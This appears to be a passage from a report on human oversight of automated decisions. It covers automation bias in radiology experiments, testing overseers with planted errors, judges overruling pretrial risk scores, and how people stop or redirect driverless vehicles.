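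A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. (This 45.5% has no connection with the knee-scan figure.)

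Both experiments took place outside normal practice. The knee readers examined no patients and looked for only one injury. Two of the researchers in that study worked for a medical AI company. In the mammography experiment, the experimenters supplied the suggestions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of software developers, notes that much research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks like these. The experiments show that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often judges or plant operators do so.

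### Can better working conditions fix this?

Bad job design may explain these results. Overseers might do better with suitable training, authority, workloads and interfaces, though the evidence for this is uneven.

Some of the most specific evidence concerns interfaces. Wang and colleagues simulated software that withheld its answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead, substituting the clinicians' own unaided answers. Misled readings fell by 41.7%, while the AI's helpful corrections fell by only 3.2%. Total errors fell by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. Nobody has confirmed the gain with people using the redesigned software.

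*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), another simulation study, found that withholding the AI's doubtful predictions helped when the human performed better than the AI, but showing all of them worked better when the AI outperformed the human. A designer therefore needs to know how well each performs alone before choosing which predictions to hide.

Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output, whereas their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from explanations. These are associations across experiments, and other differences between the experiments could explain them.

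The case for training is plausible but less well tested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on law and technology, recommends training overseers with cases the trainer knows to be wrong. The knee experiment suggests that a few examples before the job starts are not enough, though repeated practice with feedback might work better. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of reviews, reports that the reviews generally recommend remedies for bias without assessing how well they work. It adds that individual experiments have tested some, including prompts that make people think before accepting an AI's answer.

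Overseers can have too many cases to review carefully, however well they are trained. Green, a professor at the Ford School, is quoted in the Financial Times describing overseers "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which groups of three experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer for anyone who checked them all. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer account of their role and more insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which would have let them concentrate on the answers it was most likely to get wrong. The workshops collected needs and design ideas but did not test whether the resulting designs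 catch more errors.

The authority to override a system includes being able to do so without being punished. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases staff complete. This is sensible even without experimental evidence, because a reviewer who loses a bonus for every delay has a reason to approve doubtful outputs.

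The AI Act splits responsibility for these conditions awkwardly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that only providers have the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, while deployers control many of its causes, such as motivation and the organisation of work. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but cannot hire a second night operator for the deployer.

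### Testing an overseer with planted errors

An organisation can measure *d* and *f* directly by inserting known errors. Ordinary records rarely allow this, because nobody knows which real outputs were wrong, especially when the error was a wrongful detention.

The tester chooses errors that could do serious damage. For a bail score, one might be a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. For a water plant, one might be a chlorine sensor stuck at a normal reading. The tester then mixes these errors with correct outputs without telling the overseer which are which. The tester records whether the overseer noticed the problem, what they thought it was, what they did and how long it took.

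A planted error must never affect a real defendant or water supply. Courts can run tests on closed or invented case files, and water treatment plants can run them on simulators. If a test runs during normal work, someone has to intercept the planted error before anyone acts on it.

The test needs correct outputs as well as errors, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should also include errors in both directions, such as risk scores that are too high and too low. Medical researchers already run similar experiments. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. In half the cases, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

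How often errors appear also matters. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. An operator who sees one fault a month may be less alert than one who sees a fault every few cases, so a short test with many errors could overstate how well an overseer catches them.

A perfect result can also mislead if the test is small. Suppose an overseer misses a share *p* of errors. The chance of catching all *n* planted errors is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

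(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

An overseer who catches 10 out of 10 planted errors could still have a miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 planted errors with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 with no misses. At one planted error in every 50 cases, the 59-error test would take 2,950 cases.

The calculation assumes that the overseer is equally likely to miss each error and that one result does not affect the next. If ten operators split the 59 errors among them, the result describes the group, and one operator could still be much worse than the rest. The bound also applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so an overseer who catches 59 obvious mistakes may still miss a subtle one.

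### Checking procedures or measuring performance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets the law. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the assessor can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and overrule them correctly.

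| | Checking procedures | Measuring performance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Training records, job descriptions, a stop button | Errors caught, correct outputs overruled, time to a safe state |
| Main advantage | Cheap and easy to repeat | Shows what overseers do |
| Main weakness | Can pass an overseer who misses most errors | Slow and costly, and may not apply elsewhere |

Bauer argues that procedure is a poor proxy for the ability to override, which the law requires. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the knee experiment supports the argument. The clinicians in that experiment had received instruction, warnings and confidence ratings, all of which would look good on a checklist, and the AI still misled them.

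Procedural checks are still worth doing first. If the overseer has no authority to intervene or the stop button is missing, the override will fail, and showing this doesn't require an expensive experiment. But a completed checklist does not prove that the override will succeed. Langer and colleagues suggest adding empirical tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough answer. For a critical-risk system, these tests will usually include whether the overseer can spot a wrong output, since no document can establish that.

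A court or plant should set the acceptable values of *d* and *f*, and the time allowed for a stop, before it sees the results of a performance test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choices after the fact. The court or plant also has to decide when to repeat the test, because new staff or a software update can change the result.

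## When judges overrule a risk score

Researchers can study thousands of real bail decisions in which people could overrule an algorithm. In one American city, most judges who overruled a risk score made worse decisions than if they had followed it. In a Wisconsin county, automatically following a different score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the human decisions did. The studies examined different tools and compared them with people in different ways, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

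### From a criminal record to a decision

The designers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) wanted to avoid interviewing defendants, which is expensive and can raise legal problems, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report from Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee calculates the scores from records instead.

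A local table, called a Decision-Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. These frameworks differ, so two people with the same scores can receive different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

In Dane County, the recommendation goes to a court commissioner, who decides bail at the first hearing. The main choice is between a "signature bond", a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that the commissioner also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes add details about the person's job, family or ties to the area. The PSA uses none of this information, so a commissioner could in principle improve on its recommendation.

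Other officials may challenge a score before the judge sees it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where a pretrial services officer could recommend overriding the tool if a supervisor agreed. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judge's report showed both the tool's recommendation and the officer's. If a court's report gave only the officer's, the judge might mistake it for the tool's.

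### What *Loomis* requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about sentencing rather than bail, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions for using risk scores. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps the formula secret. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

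Any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings to the judge, including that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. At the time, the report also had to disclose that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.

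The duty to give independent reasons is probably more useful than the warnings, because an appeal court can examine those reasons. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment had also received warnings, and the AI still misled some of them. But a judge who gives independent reasons may still have relied on the score, because someone who has seen a high score can usually find other grounds for a harsh sentence.

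### The missing outcomes

Researchers cannot directly check whether a judge was right to overrule a recommendation for release, because nobody can see how the detained defendant would have behaved if released. Estimating that behavior from released people with the same score could be misleading, because the judge may have had a good reason for detention that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness.

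This problem can determine a study's result. Angelova and colleagues calculated that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the tool, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have got into trouble.

Random assignment narrows that range. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so it was largely chance which judge handled a defendant arrested at a particular time and place. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar people, and the lenient judges' records show what happened to many defendants whom a strict judge would have detained. The researchers used this in three steps:

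1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score. For each judge, they calculated the share released and the share of those released who missed court or had a new arrest, which they called misconduct.
2. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if the tool released everyone at or below that score.
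3. They repeated this for other scores, then compared each judge with the tool at the same overall release rate.

The result for each judge is a simple difference:

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate)

*M* is the misconduct rate among released defendants, so a positive result means the judge did worse. For example, following the tool's recommendations would mean releasing 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share with a misconduct rate of 16% would be 2.2 percentage points worse.

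Matching the release rates avoids penalizing judges for being strict or lenient. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the tool did but detained more of them would get a difference of zero.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) had earlier used random assignment to study bail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, summarises the results. The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

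Those simulations replaced the judges altogether. Rambachan later analyzed the same data and found that replacing judges only where they made systematic mistakes produced clear gains, while the gains from replacing every human decision were less clear. Neither analysis shows what judges do when they have a score and can overrule it.

### A city where most judges did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool instead of using the PSA. Like the PSA, the tool gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest.

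Judges overruled the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The study counts people who did not pay their bail as detained. The tool recommended detention much less often than release, so in every 1,000 cases judges overruled it to detain about 100 people and to release about 85.

At equal release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. For most of these judges, overrides added more errors than they removed and so failed the net-benefit condition.

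The study also estimated that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It reflects the surprising finding that 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, while the estimated rate if the court had released everyone was only 14.7%. If both figures are right, the defendants kept in jail posed less risk on average than those released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be due to chance.

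The judges might have been pursuing goals that the study did not measure, although they were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, not punishment. They could still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted offences by their cost to society. The results were also similar for missed court dates alone, which is a useful check because arrests depend partly on how police use their resources.

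About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so the results don't suggest that judges were giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

### What the better judges used

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others did, and they did so for people with similar scores and criminal records. A court therefore can't identify its best judges by counting overrides. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

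This group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so some members may have been no better than the tool. On average, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that was not in the score. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation was a better predictor. They set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions.

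In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. The survey suggests what to teach judges, but it is too small to establish that teaching it would help.

The study also found that an unrelated case could affect a judge's decisions. After a judge heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime, the judge's release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The better judges showed no detectable reaction.

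### The Dane County experiment

Dane County ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. If a case number ended in an even digit, the commissioner received a printout of the scores and recommendation. Otherwise, the commissioner decided without them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

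The trial offers another way to handle the missing outcomes. Because case numbers determined who got a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners with printouts gave signature bonds to 10 more of these people per 1,000 cases, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 10 fewer. So the researchers can measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how much of it there was to begin with.

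The printout did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions. The study counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Counts in an earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), show that the figure was 75.5%. Decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when the commissioner had not seen it.

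| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner gave a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The printout moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and the overall share with cash bail stayed at about 25%. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the PSA. That could make treatment more consistent, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right.

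Nobody in the trial followed the PSA automatically, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how it would have performed alone. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following its recommendations would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the human decisions did.

Whether the PSA alone would be worse overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. When the outcome measured was a new arrest, the human decisions were clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older general-purpose language model, and it too was harsher than the human decision-makers.

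It is unclear how many people made the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the PSA. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, refers to commissioners but does not say how many there were. If there were only a few, their personal habits could have shaped the result. The published comparisons also do not show whether some commissioners used the PSA better than others.

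The final results cover the full trial, with two years of follow-up. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect on what people did. They estimate that the type of bail changed behaviour for only about 5% of people, so even an excellent score could have achieved little by improving bail decisions.

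### Why both studies can be right

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A formula developed and tested in the city | The PSA, designed for use anywhere in the United States |
| What the human knew | Mostly a written report | The police account and information from lawyers, plus the PSA in half of cases |
| How strict the algorithm was | Adjusted to match each judge's release rate | As strict as the county's framework made it |
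| What counted as an error | Misconduct by someone released | Unnecessary cash bail, or misconduct after a signature bond |

The difference in strictness especially matters. Angelova and colleagues asked whether the tool could choose better than a judge if both released the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked what would happen if the county followed its recommendations as written. A score could rank people well and still do badly on the second test if the local framework recommended cash bail too often. Dane County could change its framework without changing the PSA.

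The judges and commissioners also had different information. Judges in the city usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. Commissioners in Dane County had more opportunity to learn something the score had missed. This may help explain why they did better relative to their algorithm, but neither study tested this directly.

Whether to give judges a tool is also a separate decision from whether to let them overrule it. The city study found that most judges would have done better by following their tool, while the Dane County trial found no benefit from introducing one. A court could see both results if its tool predicted well but its judges overruled it in the wrong cases.

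### Do judges defer too much or too little?

Judges in the city often overruled the tool, but its recommendations still influenced them. They released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. Yet their release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where a slightly higher score changed the recommendation from release to detention. These results are evidence against the general claims that judges defer to a score, as some critics fear, or ignore it, as some supporters fear.

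In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm had also recommended release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this effect by treating the recommendation as a default, with a downside for the decision-maker who rejects it. Judges could then be reluctant to overrule a high score even if they doubted it.

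Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk-scoring tool that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, the tool's effect on sentences shrank over time. Judges' departures from its advice were also related to race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Racial bias could explain this, but so could details of the cases that the data did not record.

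Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that if judges had consistently followed the Virginia tool, imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is weaker than the city study's because it assumes that imprisoned people, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. That seems fair overall, but there can still be harm in individual cases. Among people with a cash bail recommendation in Dane County, commissioners gave signature bonds to 57% when they had not seen the recommendation and 48% when they had. In roughly 8 of every 100 such cases, seeing the recommendation appears to have led commissioners to require cash bail when they otherwise would not have. Accuracy did not improve, so this extra deference had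 no measurable benefit.

### Making overrides easier to check

Courts could require a short written reason for each override. The most useful reason would identify a fact that the score leaves out and explain how it affects the risk. "No telephone number" would be easy to challenge with the court's own data, but "public safety" would not. A judge handling five-minute hearings will not write a long opinion, but even one sentence would let a reviewer see which facts judges cite repeatedly. Judges can still give a respectable reason instead of the real one, so courts should compare the stated reasons with the pattern of decisions.

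Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This could backfire if judges hear only about those failures and never about unnecessary detentions. The city's judges already became harsher after hearing about a violent crime. Better feedback would include the people who returned to court without incident, show what happened when other judges released similar defendants, and compare misconduct at equal release rates. No study described here has tested whether such feedback improves overrides.

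Reviewing individual judges is possible but needs a lot of data. In the city, judges' results in the first half of the study helped predict their results in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most estimates were too imprecise to show whether a particular judge was better or worse than the tool. A court could use these estimates to offer training or look more closely at a judge's decisions, but they would be a poor basis for discipline. Restricting overrides for everyone would prevent the best judges from improving on the tool.

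Courts should also compare overrides for defendants of different races and sexes who have the same score. Early results from Dane County suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, a difference that an overall average would hide. A gap between groups gives the court a reason to read the written explanations for those cases, but it does not prove discrimination, because the cases may differ in ways that the score does not capture. The comparison should include the overrides that pretrial officers recommend, since a judge may be accepting an officer's view.

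All of these checks work better if the court can still compare decisions made with and without the tool. Dane County ended its randomized comparison early. The county announced in a December 2019 memo by Clark-Bernhardt, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, came four years later.

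## Stopping or redirecting a driverless vehicle

A driverless car can hit someone before any human understands that something is wrong, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score has at least a few minutes to decide what to do. People can override an automated vehicle in five ways, which differ in who acts, how fast they work and what the vehicle does next.

| Override | Who acts | How quickly | What the vehicle then does |
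|---|---|---|---|
| Taking back the wheel | A person in the driver's seat | About 3 seconds on average, sometimes 20 or more | Gives up steering and braking |
| Stop request | A passenger | As long as it takes to find a stopping place | Keeps driving, then pulls over |
| Remote assistance | An employee elsewhere | Seconds, once the car has sent a request | Uses or rejects the advice, and keeps driving itself |
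| Emergency order | Police, firefighters or dispatchers | In California, 30 seconds to reach a human and two minutes to redirect a fleet | Stays still, moves as directed or leaves the area |
| Fleet halt | The company or a regulator | Days, in a recent Californian case | Stays off the roads covered by the halt |

### Taking back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves only part of the time and need a person in the driver's seat who can take over on request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies of how long drivers take to do so. The average was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

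Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Where the average takeover time was longer, drivers' times also varied more, so a system designed around the average would leave many people too little time.

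People can take much longer to resume control when the situation isn't urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator resume control when they felt ready. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

Takeover time is usually measured from an alert until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off, which may be before they understand the traffic around them. If the software doesn't recognise a hazard, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the danger unaided, as the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe would have had to.

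### A passenger's request to stop

A robotaxi passenger has no such control. Passengers of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, can press a button on the screen or in the phone app to make the car pull over, but the car keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. Because of this delay, the button can help a passenger who feels ill but is little use when a child runs into the road.

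The delay is justified because passengers often can't see what is behind the car, and an instant stop in a fast lane could cause a crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars in the state. Its deployment rules, the *Order to Adopt*, also require a way for passengers to communicate with remote staff if a failure endangers them.

### Advice from a distance

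Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents do not drive its cars or continuously monitor them. The car's software sends a question when it needs information, an agent answers, and the software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents included a US-based team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

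Companies differ in what they allow remote staff to do. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often humans intervene.

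Waymo's staffing figure sets only a loose upper limit on how often its cars need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, and the cars drive just over four million miles a week, so the agents could give one minute of attention about every six miles. If a typical answer took 30 seconds, they could handle a request about every three miles. The true rate may be far lower.

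The companies did give Markey's office some figures for latency, the time information takes to travel between car and agent. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, who make up half its remote workforce. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla provided neither an average nor a worst case. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote advice.

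The delay matters less than the time a human needs to think. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and needs a human answer before it can brake. The distance it covers before stopping is:

distance = *v* × (*t*(link) + *t*(human)) + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t*(link) is the round-trip delay, *t*(human) is the time the agent takes to answer, and *a* is the deceleration. With a half-second round trip, a three-second answer and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the result is about 60 metres:

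| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travels to the agent and back | 0.5 seconds | 6.7 metres |
| Agent looks and answers | 3 seconds | 40 metres |
| Car brakes to a stop | 1.9 seconds | 13 metres |

Replacing Waymo's overseas agents with American ones would cut the signal's round trip by about 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres of travel at this speed. Markey's office is right that delay adds risk, but even with an instant connection, the car would travel 40 metres while the agent looks and answers. A car that can brake without waiting for an agent avoids both the connection delay and the agent's response time.

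A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how little a remote human can do when a crash is imminent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the case, in which a driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says an agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. These actions were useful but could not have prevented the impact.

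Remote humans are most useful when a car has already slowed or stopped because its software is uncertain. They can identify an unusual object, suggest a way around a blocked lane or send help. They cannot prevent a collision that is a second or two away, or correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect. For example, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will not alert them to it.

For the same reasons, a car must be able to reach its safe state without them. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if the connection fails or becomes too slow. That works only if the car can find its own way out of traffic. California's rules require companies to monitor the connection continuously over a redundant network and to describe what the car will do if the connection degrades or fails.

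### The wrong answer in Austin

Remote advice can also cause an error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait in this situation. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

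The car's software then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car was behaving correctly until a human intervened. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might explain the mistake. Overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation given the agent's location, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent may have had an unclear picture or misread a clear one.

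Every company told the senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows a weakness in that assurance. The software can best reject a bad answer when it has good evidence about the scene, but it requests help when that evidence is poor.

A company could reduce this risk by requiring a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car could pass, while letting one agent's "yes" keep it waiting. The AI Act similarly requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Some cars would wait unnecessarily behind buses whose lights are off, but that seems reasonable when children may be crossing.

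Better driving software alone would not solve this problem. In December 2025, after earlier incidents with school buses, Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January incident came a month later. Federal investigators were also looking into a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed another bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

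### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is usually safer than one whose software can't interpret the situation, but this depends on where it stops. A stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision on a freeway. California asks companies to describe how a failing car will come to a controlled stop, including how it will move a safe distance from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". A car with a serious steering fault may have to stop where it is.

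Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described this sequence in a 2024 report that Cruise had commissioned. Staying still would have been much safer, but the software had not detected her under the car.

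During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. So many cars asked at the same time that the answers came late.

Staffing for an average day would not prevent this, because a blackout makes the cars' requests arrive together. A company could hire more agents, but it would be hard to keep enough on duty for a rare emergency. Letting the cars handle a failed traffic light without contacting an agent would be more reliable.

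Someone also has to move a driverless car that can't move itself. Writing for a lobby group of Californian cities in August 2026, Conklin complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that companies had no duty to send help to the scene. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The fines give companies little reason to clear a shorter blockage quickly, even though half an hour is a long time to wait at a fire.

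### Orders from police and firefighters

Emergency workers may need to move a driverless car that is working normally. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets officials nearby reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the car has an override system that someone at the scene can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it.

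Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area that cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. A car travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in that time, so the order can keep later cars away from a fire but may not stop one already approaching. The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, after which the operator still has to understand the request and carry it out.

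These limits suit a car parked across a fire station's exit. They are too slow for a car driving towards firefighters, so the car's software must recognise firefighters and their signals without a call. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down.

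### Halting the fleet

The day before that encounter, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on California's freeways. The DMV's spokesman called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order became public on 17 November.

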